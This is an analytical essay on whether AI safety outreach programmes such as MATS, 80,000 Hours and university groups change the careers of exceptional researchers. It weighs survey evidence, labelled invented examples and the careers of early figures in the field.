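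In a related exchange, one participant doubted that outsiders could easily do better, because judging the results takes expertise in AI safety strategy that even grantmakers struggle to hire. A philanthropy adviser replied that people in AI safety often say the usual rules don't apply to them. The adviser added that a grantmaker's job is to choose the best available grant, which is different from measuring what a grant achieved.

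Following up rejected applicants would be a clear improvement, but it would mostly measure the effect on typical entrants. If one applicant in a hundred is exceptional, a MATS cohort of 120 contains one or two such people, so even a randomised trial would need many cohorts to show whether the fellowship changed what they did. The lack of good studies is therefore a reason to doubt the programmes' claims about their average effect, but it is little evidence either way about their effect on exceptional people.

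### When outreach does harm

Bergal accepts that capacity-building can misrepresent the ideas to a wide audience, alienate people who would have been sympathetic, and give power to people who make the field worse. She counts Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and major donor to effective altruism who was later convicted of fraud, among the substantial negatives. Her best guess is that the benefits have been much larger, though she does not argue for this in detail.

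Her readers were more worried that outreach feeds capabilities research. Someone from MATS answered that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. They guessed that adding one median safety researcher offsets adding about 100 median capabilities researchers, though they didn't think ten would be crazy. On either guess, MATS would do far more good than harm.

That calculation uses median researchers, but the most serious charge against outreach concerns a handful of founders. One commenter argued that, loosely speaking, the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic resulted from efforts to draw attention to extinction risk. The commenter thought that if those companies count, capacity-building has probably done much more harm than good so far. Bergal replied that anyone who blames capacity-building for the companies must also credit it with the whole movement concerned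 about catastrophic risk. She doubts that the world would have gained much time without that movement, and thinks it would have faced the same dangers with less understanding. She also expects outreach to speed up AI much less from now on, because so many other people and so much other money have entered the industry.

If outreach, in the broad sense that includes writing, led a few very capable people to start AI companies, it changed what some of the most consequential people in the industry did. A sceptic who makes this charge can't also hold that outreach leaves exceptional people's careers unchanged. A few people would then account for much of the harm from outreach as well as much of the good, and one such founder could do more harm than a great many alumni in safety jobs do good.

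## The quantities on which the two views differ

Both sides accept that outreach brings some people into AI safety and that some of its alumni would have come anyway. They disagree about how many, and above all about which ones. Simple arithmetic helps to separate their claims. For each level of ability, the gain from outreach is the number of people it reaches, times the value of each person's work in the field, times the rise in each person's chance of entering. The total is the sum over all levels:

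gain = Σ nᵢ × vᵢ × (pᵢ − qᵢ)

nᵢ is the number of people reached at ability level i, and vᵢ is the value of one such person's work. Each person has a chance pᵢ of entering AI safety with outreach and qᵢ without it.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that outreach reaches 1,000 people. If they entered the field, ten of them would do work worth 100 units each and the other 990 would do work worth one unit each. Outreach raises each of the 990 people's chance of entering from 2% to 6%, which adds 990 × 1 × 0.04 = 39.6 units. The total gain then depends on how the ten respond.

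| Chance that each of the ten enters, without and with outreach | Extra people who enter | Gain in units | Value of everyone who enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 6%, like everyone else | 40.0 | 79.6 | 119.4 |
| 90% and 92% | 39.8 | 59.6 | 979.4 |
| 10% and 40% | 42.6 | 339.6 | 459.4 |

Ngo's supporters believe something like the middle row. If Bergal is right that outreach changes the careers of even the very best, the bottom row is closer to the truth. Yudkowsky's position would be a further case, in which the ten are unlikely to enter usefully and outreach doesn't raise their chances. The gain would then be only the 39.6 units from everyone else.

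The last column gives the gain a programme would claim if it took credit for everyone who enters. In the middle row this is 979.4 units, about 16 times the true gain. A funder who compared programmes by the quality of their alumni would also get the order wrong, because alumni quality is highest in the row where outreach achieves least.

Counting only the extra entrants avoids that mistake but ignores how valuable those entrants are. Outreach adds about 40 people in all three rows, so even a perfect study of how many careers it changed could hardly distinguish them. Multiplying the extra entrants by the average value of the people reached (1.99 units) gives 79.2 for the middle row and 84.8 for the bottom one, but the true figures are 59.6 and 339.6. This shortcut is accurate only if people's response to outreach is unrelated to their ability, which is what the two sides dispute.

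Published estimates tend to simplify the question. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) describes a model, built for the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that estimates how many years of research a programme's participants will do with and without the programme, then adjusts them for ability, the relevance of the subject and other factors. In its simplest example, a programme supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years. That comes to an expected 11.6 years of relevant research, compared with none if the programme had not steered them to a relevant subject.

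In the full model, the younger participants in each programme have an average ability of 0.9 to 1.1 times that of the machine learning research community, and PhD students in a student group about 1.5 times. According to a footnote, ability might vary by several orders of magnitude once researchers have publication records, but nobody could be nearly so confident beforehand. This is a reasonable way to forecast a typical cohort, but it doesn't account for a programme whose main effect is on one participant in a hundred.

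A few career changes account for much of the impact that 80,000 Hours has estimated for its work. In its annual review for 2018, 80,000 Hours (2019) rated the career changes it had influenced at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, according to how much extra impact it expected from its own contribution. It had recorded about 2,140 changes for the better, and the 21 rated 100 or above accounted for nearly half of the points. It thought the true differences in impact were even larger. But the top group included managers as well as promising researchers, so the ratings do not show that outreach moved exceptional researchers in particular.

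The example also partly supports Ngo's wish to aim outreach at the very best people. If the ten go from 90% to 92%, reaching one of them is still worth two units, while reaching one of the 990 is worth 0.04. A programme that could find exceptional people could therefore spend up to 50 times as much per person as a broad one and do as well.

### Early arrival

The example so far includes only conversions, meaning people who would never have entered the field without outreach. Outreach can also bring in someone sooner who would have entered anyway, and this can be worth more than a conversion.

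In the middle row, nine of the ten would come anyway. Suppose that useful work is possible for only five more years, and that an exceptional person achieves the 100 units over those five years, at 20 units a year. If outreach brings the nine in now instead of two years from now, it adds 9 × 2 × 20 = 360 units, which is more than the gain from conversion in any row of the table. Adding the 59.6 units from conversion gives 419.6, so a programme that claimed 979.4 would be overstating its effect by a factor of 2.3 instead of 16.

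As with Hazell's fellowship, the value of a conversion relative to a speed-up depends heavily on how long the useful period lasts. A conversion is worth two and a half times as much as a two-year speed-up if five years are left, and 15 times as much if 30 years are left. A delay also takes away a larger share of a researcher's productive time when they need training first. If training takes a year and five years are left, someone who starts now has four productive years, while someone who starts two years late has only two.

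Starting earlier can matter even without a deadline. The Center for AI Safety's model discounts research by 20% a year, on the grounds that people who join a young subfield early can shape how it grows. At that rate, starting two years sooner is worth 36% of a long career (1 − 0.8²), close to the 40% in the invented example. The discount rate also affects how the model's four student programmes rank. The student group comes first at a very high rate, because some of its members are already doing PhDs, but ties for last at a very low one.

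*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* acknowledges an argument for the opposite view, that the most useful safety work may need more advanced models and better concepts than exist now. If most of the value lies in the last year before some critical point, a person who enters the field two years late can still work during that year. Entering earlier is then worth only what the extra experience adds to that year's work.

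To estimate the value of speed-ups, 80,000 Hours asked donors and researchers how much it would be worth, in donations to a fund for long-term causes, for someone to start several years sooner in one of the roles behind its 100-point ratings. They typically answered $1 million to $3 million. 80,000 Hours warned that this method might overstate its impact. When it rates a career change, it allows for the chance that the change would have happened without its help and the chance that the person would later have reached an equally good role. Together these adjustments can cut a case's value by less than 20% or more than 80%, so misjudging them could change the result by a factor of four.

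People describing their own careers often report a speed-up. Michael Page, a lawyer who went on to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought him into direct work two years earlier "in expectation". That could mean two years for certain or a one-in-five chance of ten years, which are different kinds of effect. Catherine Brewer, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that being around people in Oxford who already thought about AI safety led her to take it seriously perhaps six months sooner. For an exceptional person in the invented example, six months would be worth ten units. But Brewer added that this had led her to a summer fellowship, so a small speed-up may have had further effects that the six-month estimate doesn't include.

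The career of Max Nadeau, who makes grants for technical research at Coefficient Giving, shows how early arrival and conversion can be hard to tell apart. In high school he already thought that human-level AI would come in his lifetime and that it was important for it to go well, but he had no idea anyone was working on it. He calls a 2022 workshop "a major acceleration" to his career, and says meeting the people at Harvard who worked on AI safety made a real difference. Without them, he might have found the field a year later, or taken another job first and stayed in it. An interviewer who asks only whether someone would have entered anyway will miss the difference between those two outcomes.

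### The alternative career

The formula counts the full value of a person's work in AI safety, as if they would otherwise have done nothing of consequence. The correct figure is that value minus the value of whatever they would have done instead.

In the bottom row of the table, outreach adds three exceptional people on average, worth 300 units. The gain rises to 360 if each would otherwise have done capabilities research that caused 20 units of harm, and falls to 120 if each would otherwise have done 60 units of good by preventing pandemics. The same correction applies to speed-ups, because someone who would have spent the two years learning to run large experiments loses less by waiting than someone who would have spent them in an unrelated job.

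Bergal's best-known example is Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. He expected to go into finance and came close to accepting a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street, an alternative whose effect on the world would probably have been close to neutral. 80,000 Hours helped Cullen, a law student, move into AI policy. He had been planning either to practice corporate law and donate money or to work on environmental or prison law. Any of Cullen's alternatives might have done good, so the gain from his move depends on how much more valuable one thinks AI policy is.

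One reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* worried that fieldbuilders ignore the good people would have done in their previous work. The reader had met dozens of people who seemed to be under pressure to work on AI whatever their skills, and couldn't see why someone with long experience of feeding the homeless or working in public health should switch. Another participant in the discussion replied that two doctors from public health now do exceptional work on AI risk. Their example shows that switching can be worthwhile, but two cases aren't enough to estimate how often it is.

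The value of diverting people from capabilities research depends heavily on how harmful that research is. If one safety researcher offsets 100 capabilities researchers, the rate given by the MATS staff member, keeping a typical person out of capabilities work adds only 1% to the value of recruiting them. If one offsets ten, it adds 10%. The rate is expected to be lopsided because far fewer people work on safety. Another participant illustrated this with invented numbers: if a programme sent 500 people into a capabilities field of 10,000 and 500 into a safety field of 1,000, the ratio between the fields would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. That is progress only if the danger depends on this ratio. If it depends on absolute progress in capabilities, the 500 people added to that field could still do net harm.

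Similarly, if an outreach alumnus takes a job that somebody else would have filled, the gain is only the difference in how well the two would do it, plus the value of whatever the other candidate does instead. A reader of 80,000 Hours' review raised this point about its highest-rated cases, many of which involved competitive posts at effective altruism organisations.

The problem is worse if the field can't absorb everyone who wants to join. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations, even those with money to hire, were short of senior people to supervise newcomers and so took only people who needed little supervision. In the extreme case of a fixed number of places, another typical entrant displaces a similar one and adds almost nothing, while an exceptional entrant who displaces a typical one still adds 99 units. A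 shortage of supervisors therefore makes it more important to know whether outreach brings in exceptional people who wouldn't otherwise enter.

### How automated research changes the sum

AI systems now do some of the work that newcomers would have learned from. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it says could also work on safety and alignment.

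The automation of research is uneven. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of research tasks of two to four hours unaided, and 79% of checks on training runs. They were failing 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. In the September figures, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. These figures come from one company and mostly concern making AI more capable, so they are only a rough guide to alignment research.

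The reader who guessed that half of the field's newcomers would never overtake AI systems at research was applying this trend to outreach. Someone replied that nobody needs five years of research experience to be useful, because recruiting attracts the smartest people, who will already be using the models to improve their work, and because models help newcomers fill gaps in their knowledge. The first reader agreed about the five years but expected that newcomers would soon need some minimum of knowledge. Those without it would be managing AI agents, a job another agent could do. Mentors would also gain less from working with them, so they would get fewer chances to learn. The reader conceded that the argument applies much less to policy and communications.

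Short timelines leave little time even for older recruits, though Bergal thought they weakened the case mainly for work with high-school students. Someone who started in December 2026 and took a year to become useful would have about three months before OpenAI's target date, and someone who started a year later would have none. OpenAI may miss the target, and it intends the system to work under human supervision, so people may still be useful after that date.

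Automation also seems likely to widen the gap between stronger and weaker researchers. People in the MATS Research interviews said that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accept bad code without noticing. Organisations still mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda. But most of the technical organisations expected people who can create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the execution. David Demitri Africa, who writes about automating alignment research, likewise expects good research taste to become much more valuable as execution gets easier. He would stop funding people for their ability to implement other people's ideas.

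In the invented example, suppose half of the 990's work becomes worthless and agents triple the value of the ten's work. The gain from typical recruits falls from 39.6 to 19.8 units. If the ten go from 90% to 92%, the total gain is 79.8 units, and three-quarters of it comes from the ten, up from one-third. If they go from 10% to 40%, the total is 919.8. The bottom row was nearly six times as good as the middle one before automation and is now more than eleven times as good, so being wrong about how exceptional people respond to outreach now matters more.

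This assumes that exceptional recruits develop good research taste in time to use it. Africa's argument and the interviews are largely about researchers who already have it, and most talented 20-year-olds don't. If learning it takes five years, automation could make today's best senior researchers much more productive while leaving the best newcomers little to do. That would favour approaching accomplished people in neighbouring fields, who could bring some of their judgement with them.

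### What the evidence has to supply

To settle the dispute, someone would need at least rough values for these quantities:

- **Reach:** how many exceptional people outreach actually contacts, since they may avoid introductory courses or already be in the field.
- **Entry without outreach:** the chance that those people would come anyway, which also limits how much outreach could add.
- **Entry with outreach:** the chance after contact, for exceptional people separately from everyone else.
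- **Time gained:** how much sooner people arrive, and how many useful years remain.
- **Relative value:** how much more an exceptional researcher achieves than a typical one, now and as AI takes over more of the work.
- **The alternative:** what the person would otherwise have done, including any harm from capabilities research.
- **Displacement:** whether a new entrant adds to the field's work or takes a place that somebody else would have filled.
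- **Cost:** the money spent on outreach and the research that recruiters and mentors give up to do it.

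## What researchers say brought them into the field

The simplest way to study these quantities is to ask people in the field how they got there. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, did this on a large scale in 2020 and 2023. Its surveys are good evidence that outreach has reached many promising people, but much weaker evidence about how many of them would have entered the field without it.

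### Whom Open Philanthropy asked in 2020

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants for building the effective altruism community, ran the first survey between September and November 2020. Rose published the results in seven posts, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021). The respondents were doing or considering work that Open Philanthropy thought especially important for humanity's long-term future. This included biosecurity and recruiting people to such work as well as AI risk, so the answers don't come only from AI safety researchers.

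Open Philanthropy drew up the list by asking well-connected advisers in each field to recommend people whose careers seemed likely to do a great deal of good. As a rough guide, an adviser should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation rather than lose the person from the field. Rose and Zabel mainly wanted to learn about recent outreach, so the adviser also had to have noticed the person, or come to think much more highly of them, since mid-2017. Candidates also had to know effective altruism well enough, or have close enough ties to someone in the community, that a long questionnaire about it wouldn't seem strange to them.

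Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, a very high response rate for a survey that Rose guesses took most people about three hours, though Open Philanthropy offered each of them $200. Non-response can't have distorted the results much, but the choice of whom to invite could have. Rose and Zabel concentrated on recent arrivals and passed over many of the founders and old guard, who Ngo thinks are disproportionately the field's best thinkers. They would probably also have missed a brilliant researcher who came to AI safety through a university laboratory without any involvement in effective altruism. Leaving out such people would exaggerate how important outreach is to the best researchers.

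The people they did reach had strong academic backgrounds. Rose reports that 61% had studied at one of 15 top-ranked universities. That includes 44% who had been undergraduates at one, compared with about 15% in a 2019 survey of the wider effective altruism movement.

### What the respondents credited

Rose and Zabel began with an open question. Respondents thought back to their teens and listed whatever had raised their expected positive impact above what was normal for people of similar ability and background, such as their siblings or classmates. The instructions told them not to limit themselves to effective altruism. Each person then picked the four factors that had mattered most, which produced 867 answers in total. Open Philanthropy sorted the answers by type, and its rounded figures imply roughly this breakdown:

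| Type of factor | Share of the 867 answers |
|---|---|
| Specific organisations | 15% |
| Specific people the respondent had dealt with | 12% |
| Books, blogs and other written work | 6% |
| Local groups, student groups and online forums | 4% |
| Other things clearly linked to effective altruism or related communities, such as "conversations with EAs" | 11% |
| Everything else | 51% |

Rose estimates that 45 to 50% of the answers had a clear link to effective altruism or to related communities such as the rationalists. That is a large share for a question that also drew answers like "my mom". But only about a fifth of the answers named organisations or groups, and the organisations include research institutes and employers as well as bodies that recruit. If writing doesn't count as outreach, the books and blogs don't count either. Many of the personal contacts might not count, since friends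 can talk about AI risk without anyone organising it.

Respondents then rated 34 organisations, written works and meeting places that Rose and Zabel had chosen in advance. An influence gained one, three or ten points depending on how much it had helped the respondent do good, or lost one, three or ten depending on how much it had hindered them. No influence received more than 10% of the total, and the highest-scoring ones got about 40 times as many points as the lowest. Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts would have over 100 times the impact of the rest, so they concluded that the differences were smaller than they had expected.

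Several influences ranked near the top however Rose analysed the answers: 80,000 Hours, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences. The writings of Yudkowsky and of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer ranked as high as some organisations.

The exact order depended on the wording of the question. In the figures that Open Philanthropy recommends using, local groups came first or tied for first when people answered freely, but fourth or seventh when they worked from the list. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when people saw its name on the list, and 13th or 15th when they did not. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth contradicted themselves by naming one organisation, work or group among their top factors and later ranking it below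 another that was not among them.

Rose and Zabel also asked how people first came across the ideas. Open Philanthropy found that a friend, relative or other personal contact played some part in 36% of cases. Not all of the other respondents entered unaided in the sense that Ngo's supporters mean, since some had attended a student group's event or heard about the ideas in a philosophy class. But some clearly went looking, including four who described finding 80,000 Hours by searching online for something like careers that do good.

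The median respondent was 20 at first contact. When Open Philanthropy asked what age would have been best, the average answer was about 16, and only five respondents wished they had heard later. Many said they would have chosen a different subject at university. If these respondents are right, many promising people lost several years before entering the field, which supports the claim that outreach can be worthwhile even for those who would eventually enter anyway. Rose warns, though, that people may remember their younger selves as more sympathetic to the ideas than they were.

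### Student groups, and a puzzle about MIT

Student groups are the most familiar kind of organised recruiting. Rose counts 155 of the 217 respondents in 2020 who had some involvement with a local group, most often at a university. A fair number had founded or run the groups they credited. Founders can't have joined the field because of a group that didn't exist yet, although some said that running one had drawn them further into the ideas.

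The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received nearly 80% of the credit that went to groups at the 15 top-ranked universities. They were older than many of the others, which gave them more time to influence people. Rose suggested there might be room for much more impact at universities such as MIT and Princeton, where groups had received little credit.

But MIT was already producing many respondents. Rose reports that 7% of them had been undergraduates there, compared with 8% each for Oxford and Cambridge, which have nearly three times as many undergraduates. An MIT undergraduate was therefore about twice as likely to end up in the survey as one from Oxford or Cambridge, even though MIT's own group got little of the credit. Yale's rate was similar to MIT's, while Harvard's and Stanford's were closer to those of Oxford and Cambridge.

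This is what one would expect if able, technically minded students often entered the field without a strong local group, but it is weak evidence because the comparison involves only about 15 people from MIT and 17 from each of the English universities. An unusually high proportion of MIT students also study technical subjects, and they can easily attend events at Harvard, in the same city. Some may have come through 80,000 Hours or a workshop elsewhere. Still, the credit a university's group receives is a poor guide to how many people from that university will enter the field.

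### Whether the most promising people answered differently

The 2020 survey also contains the closest thing to a published test of outreach on exceptional people. Open Philanthropy gave each respondent a weight for the expected altruistic value of their career, so a person with a weight of 200 counted as much as two people with weights of 100. One adviser assigned weights to all 217 respondents from their CVs, their career plans and comments from people who knew them, but was often guessing. Other advisers corrected the weights where they disagreed, and the team averaged the results. Most weights were below 100, and a few were far above it.

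Rose then calculated the main results with and without the weights. Outreach mostly didn't lose credit when the weights were applied, as one might expect it to if the most promising people had entered without outreach while everyone else needed it. Open Philanthropy found that things that had helped many respondents had generally also helped a large share of those whose careers looked most valuable.

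With the weights, Rose found that university groups' share of the credit for all local groups rose from 64% to 76%, and that the share of the four leading universities rose from 44% to 53%. These figures compare groups only with each other. Open Philanthropy also compared groups and forums with organisations and written works, using people's most important factors. There, the weighting slightly raised the share for groups and forums and slightly lowered it for written works, the opposite of what one would expect if the best people mostly came to the field through reading. This change barely appeared in the ratings of the 34 influences.

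OpenAI was the clearest exception. Weighting raised its score a lot because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit OpenAI. This is weak evidence about recruiting, since a good job can make someone more effective after they enter the field. The weighting may also be circular, because an adviser might rate someone's career highly partly for their work at OpenAI, and that person would then name OpenAI as an influence. Similarly, a well-known student group could have introduced its members to the advisers who later rated them.

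The weights have other weaknesses as a measure of exceptional researchers. They cover people in policy, biosecurity and community-building, and they reflect how important the advisers thought each cause was. Open Philanthropy says that people with longer records tended to get higher weights, because they had more time to do something impressive and the advisers were less uncertain about them. An outstanding 22-year-old would probably have received a middling weight.

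Weighting also makes the results depend heavily on a few individuals. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 212 respondents had a weight of 50 and the other five had a weight of 1,000. The five would hold about a third of the total weight. If two of them had belonged to the same student group by coincidence, that alone would add 13% of the total weight to the group's share. Rose found that the main results changed little without the lowest-weighted 30% of respondents, whose weights were the least certain. To test Ngo's view, one would do the reverse and look only at the ten or so respondents with the highest weights. Open Philanthropy has not published such an analysis and keeps the weights confidential, which is understandable, since the results could expose individuals.

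Even with perfect weights, the survey would only show that the best people found outreach helpful. It would not test the claim of the reader who answered Ngo by counting "0" impressive people who needed outreach. Someone can truthfully report that a student group helped them a lot and still have been certain to enter the field without it. The weighted results do make it hard to believe that outreach reaches only mediocre people, or that the most promising ones ignore it.

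### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy's second survey had 329 respondents, who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included staff at AI companies and safety organisations as well as people just starting out. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports how many of them listed each influence among their top four when they answered without a list in front of them. These are some of the results:

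| Influence | Share of respondents who named it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Writing by Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism | 5% |
| LessWrong | 4% |
| Singer's writing | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| MATS | 2% |
| An online introductory course in AI safety | 2% |

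In all, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. This is a share of people, so it doesn't measure how much of the influence on them came from outreach. If everyone had named four things, and 60% had included exactly one that the team was funding, those would make up only 15% of all the answers. Nor can we tell from the 60% whether outreach had become more important since 2020, because the earlier figure of 45 to 50% was a share of answers and covered everything linked to effective altruism, including books and friends.

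Writing was again a common answer. Respondents mentioned six authors, including Yudkowsky, 101 times in total. Since one person could name several authors, between 11% and 31% of respondents must have credited at least one of the six. Bergal's table doesn't show how many of those people also named a university group or another programme. That overlap matters because Ngo's supporters would probably say that someone who credited only Yudkowsky's essays entered the field unaided, while someone who credited the essays and a workshop might have needed both.

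The survey mainly captures influences from 2020 to 2022, when many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now. It also largely predates the current fellowships. Only six people named MATS, which was then very new, so its low score is weak evidence about MATS today. The high scores of university groups may not hold today either. Bergal's table counts every respondent equally, so readers can't tell from it, as they can from the 2020 results, whether the most promising people answered differently.

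### Why an influence is not a counterfactual effect

Suppose a student group attracts 100 able students, and 30 of them enter AI safety and name the group as a major influence. A survey of those 30 will give the same result whether 2 or 28 of them would have entered without the group. To tell the difference, someone would have to find out what happened to similar students at universities without one. The survey also leaves out the other 70, some of whom might have entered if the group hadn't put them off.

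Rose says one of the survey's big limitations is that almost all of its data concern success stories. People who started towards the field and turned away are missing, as are people who would have started under different conditions. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, which draws on interviews with eleven researchers, includes a similar warning about survivorship bias. To learn something about the missing people, Rose and Zabel asked respondents to imagine others very much like themselves who had not yet encountered these ideas, and to suggest how to reach them. Open Philanthropy received 126 answers, which could only be guesses by people who had entered the field, and found them too varied to point to any single approach.

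Credit also adds up differently from causal effects. Suppose a researcher read one of Bostrom's books, made friends in a student group and had a call with a career adviser. If any one of these would have been enough, all three were real influences, but removing just one would have changed nothing. If the researcher needed all three, removing any one would have kept them out of the field. They might fill in the survey identically in both cases, and a chart that divides credit into shares adding up to 100% cannot correctly show the effect of removing one influence in either case.

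Some people seem to have had more than one route into the field. Open Philanthropy noticed that 13 respondents had found two sets of ideas separately, such as LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and only later learned that they were connected. Rose guesses that the true number is much higher, since the survey didn't ask about this. Removing one source might have made little difference to these people, but removing both might have mattered.

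Rose had to judge replaceability even to sort the answers. If a friend casually recommended Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel and the respondent then spent a lot of time on LessWrong, Rose credited the novel rather than the friend, reasoning that only the friend was replaceable. This is reasonable, but it assumes an answer to part of the counterfactual question. Rose admits that the distinction may be inconsistent and perhaps a mistake.

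The circumstances of both surveys probably pushed respondents towards crediting outreach. In 2020, the funder could see each respondent's answers, and respondents knew that it was interested in effective altruism. Some of the advisers who had recommended them worked at organisations on the list. In 2023, as Bergal acknowledges, some of the names came from the outreach organisations. Other biases push the opposite way. People who like to think of themselves as independent may play down how much persuasion they needed, and some may forget a short conversation that changed their plans but remember a book they would have read anyway. There is no good way to work out the net effect, so nobody can correct the figures by, say, halving them.

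Rose and Zabel told respondents in the 2020 questionnaire that a later section would deal with counterfactuals, such as "would another event have had a similar impact if this one didn't?" None of the seven posts reports the answers. Rose explains that the public version leaves out some results to protect privacy, or because they didn't contribute to the main conclusions, and that a fuller version exists for people who might use it in their work. The answers would still be people's guesses about their own lives, but they would be much more relevant to the dispute than the rankings are, especially if the most highly weighted respondents differed from the rest.

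### Closer attempts to measure the difference

A few outreach organisations have published estimates of their own influence. In its review of 2020, CEA looked at 145 members of groups that had benefited from ten of its major grants the year before. It judged that 86 of them had taken significant action based on a good understanding of effective altruism. It rated the group's influence on the person as weak in 64 of those cases, moderate in 19 and strong in three.

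CEA had an interest in finding large effects, so its low grades are more believable than high ones would have been. They suggest that many active members can credit a group even if it greatly changes few careers. The grants may still have been worthwhile, because if impact is heavy-tailed, the three strong cases could be worth more than the other 83 together. CEA also thought these grants slightly less promising than its later ones, and not all the members were heading for AI safety.

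MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 programme how they might otherwise have spent the time. It reports that 24% might have done alignment research on their own, 13% might have done it with a mentor, 21% might have worked at a technology company on something unrelated to alignment, and 13% might have taken classes. People could choose several answers, so between 24% and 37% thought they might have done alignment research anyway. The programme may have improved or sped up these participants' work, but it probably didn't bring them into the field. The question covered only one winter, though, and some of those who would have worked elsewhere could have come to AI safety a year later.

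The more recent surveys mostly cover other topics. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 former MATS participants told the programme how it had helped them. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. It treats these answers as the participants' own views and warns against reading them as controlled estimates. The answers also describe what happened after people had applied to a safety fellowship, when most must already have been interested in the subject.

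The same year, 80,000 Hours surveyed people who run safety organisations. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) describes the staff they want and the qualities they find hardest to get, but the survey didn't cover how their best people came to the field. The managers are well placed to identify exceptional researchers, whose histories someone could then trace.

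## How leading researchers actually entered

Few of the leading people in AI safety who have described their careers started working on the problem as soon as they heard of it. Most knew about the danger for years while they did something else. Sometimes their own reasoning or something they had read finally led them to switch, but often it was another person, a programme or the progress of AI.

### Forty years of warnings

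The idea that superhuman machines could be dangerous is much older than the field of AI safety. In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine that could design better machines would set off an "explosion", after which people would hand over all problems of science and technology to machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, quotes his view that this could end in utopia or extermination. He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

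In March 1993, Vernor Vinge presented an essay at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He also asked whether anyone could prevent or steer this. The magazine *Whole Earth Review* published a version for a wider public that winter.

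Neither warning started a research field. *Timeline of AI safety* describes 1950 to 2000 as a period of fiction and scientific speculation. The people who then built the first institutions were young. Eliezer Yudkowsky read Vinge as a teenager, but spent several years trying to bring superhuman AI closer before he turned to safety around 2000. Nick Bostrom worried about the danger early on, but he was a doctoral student and needed years to reach a position from which he could found the Future of Humanity Institute.

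In the discussion of Richard Ngo's views, Wei Dai asked why nobody with credentials and standing had founded the field first. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, and has contributed to AI safety for many years, according to Forethought's interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy*. Ngo was not surprised, because he thinks young people and outsiders usually pioneer new fields, while older people have more to lose and think more within existing frameworks. Dai replied that cryptography, game theory and the theory of computation all had more established founders, though he granted that those fields were narrower and more mathematical. The history is more mixed than either of them suggests, since Alan Turing was a young mathematician when he published his 1936 paper on computation, and Ralph Merkle began his work on public-key cryptography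 as an undergraduate.

The years before 2000 are weak evidence about whether exceptional researchers would enter AI safety without outreach today. Nobody was recruiting then, and I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge did not make AI safety their life's work, though both had the ability and knew the argument for it. But there were also no jobs, grants or colleagues in the field, and AI was too weak for useful experiments. People who notice the danger today have much more reason to act on it.

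### Two people who came through reading

Dai is also the early participant who read a Vinge novel, *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in 1994 and went into cryptography. In the novel, a superintelligence threatens a galactic civilisation. He tells the story more fully in *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*. Dai expected better people to work on AI safety and thought he was neither clever nor conscientious enough to contribute, so he took no AI courses. He chose applied cryptography as an indirect way to help, because more secure networks would reduce the danger.

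Dai released Crypto++, an open-source cryptography library, in 1995, and in 1998 he described b-money, a digital currency that anticipated Bitcoin. He did not begin posting on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence, until 2002, according to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. By 2004 he was arguing there for a pause in AI development.

Better information might have saved Dai several years, although in 1994, when he was a student, there was hardly anyone to give it to him. But if a recruiter had talked him straight into AI research then, he might have become a less original thinker. He attributes much of his later success to a habit of doubting his own ideas, which he thinks he learned in cryptography, where other people soon find the flaws in a proposal. He also credits his financial independence, which let him think about whatever he liked.

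One reader of the essay was struck that someone as able as Dai had thought himself not good enough, and then wondered whether there was any point in their own efforts. Outsiders can't easily tell people who underrate themselves from people who are right to hold back. Dai did not press on, which counts against the idea that the best people will do so regardless.

Paul Christiano is a better example of an exceptional researcher who entered the field without outreach. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he began thinking about AI "in 2010 or so", and he was making forecasts by 2011. In December 2010, while still an undergraduate, he posted a scheme on LessWrong for using cryptography to contain an unfriendly AI. He finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and joined OpenAI, where he came to lead the language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). There was very little organised recruiting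 in 2010, so it can hardly have been decisive. Without LessWrong he might have taken longer to find people to argue with, but nothing suggests that he needed much encouragement.

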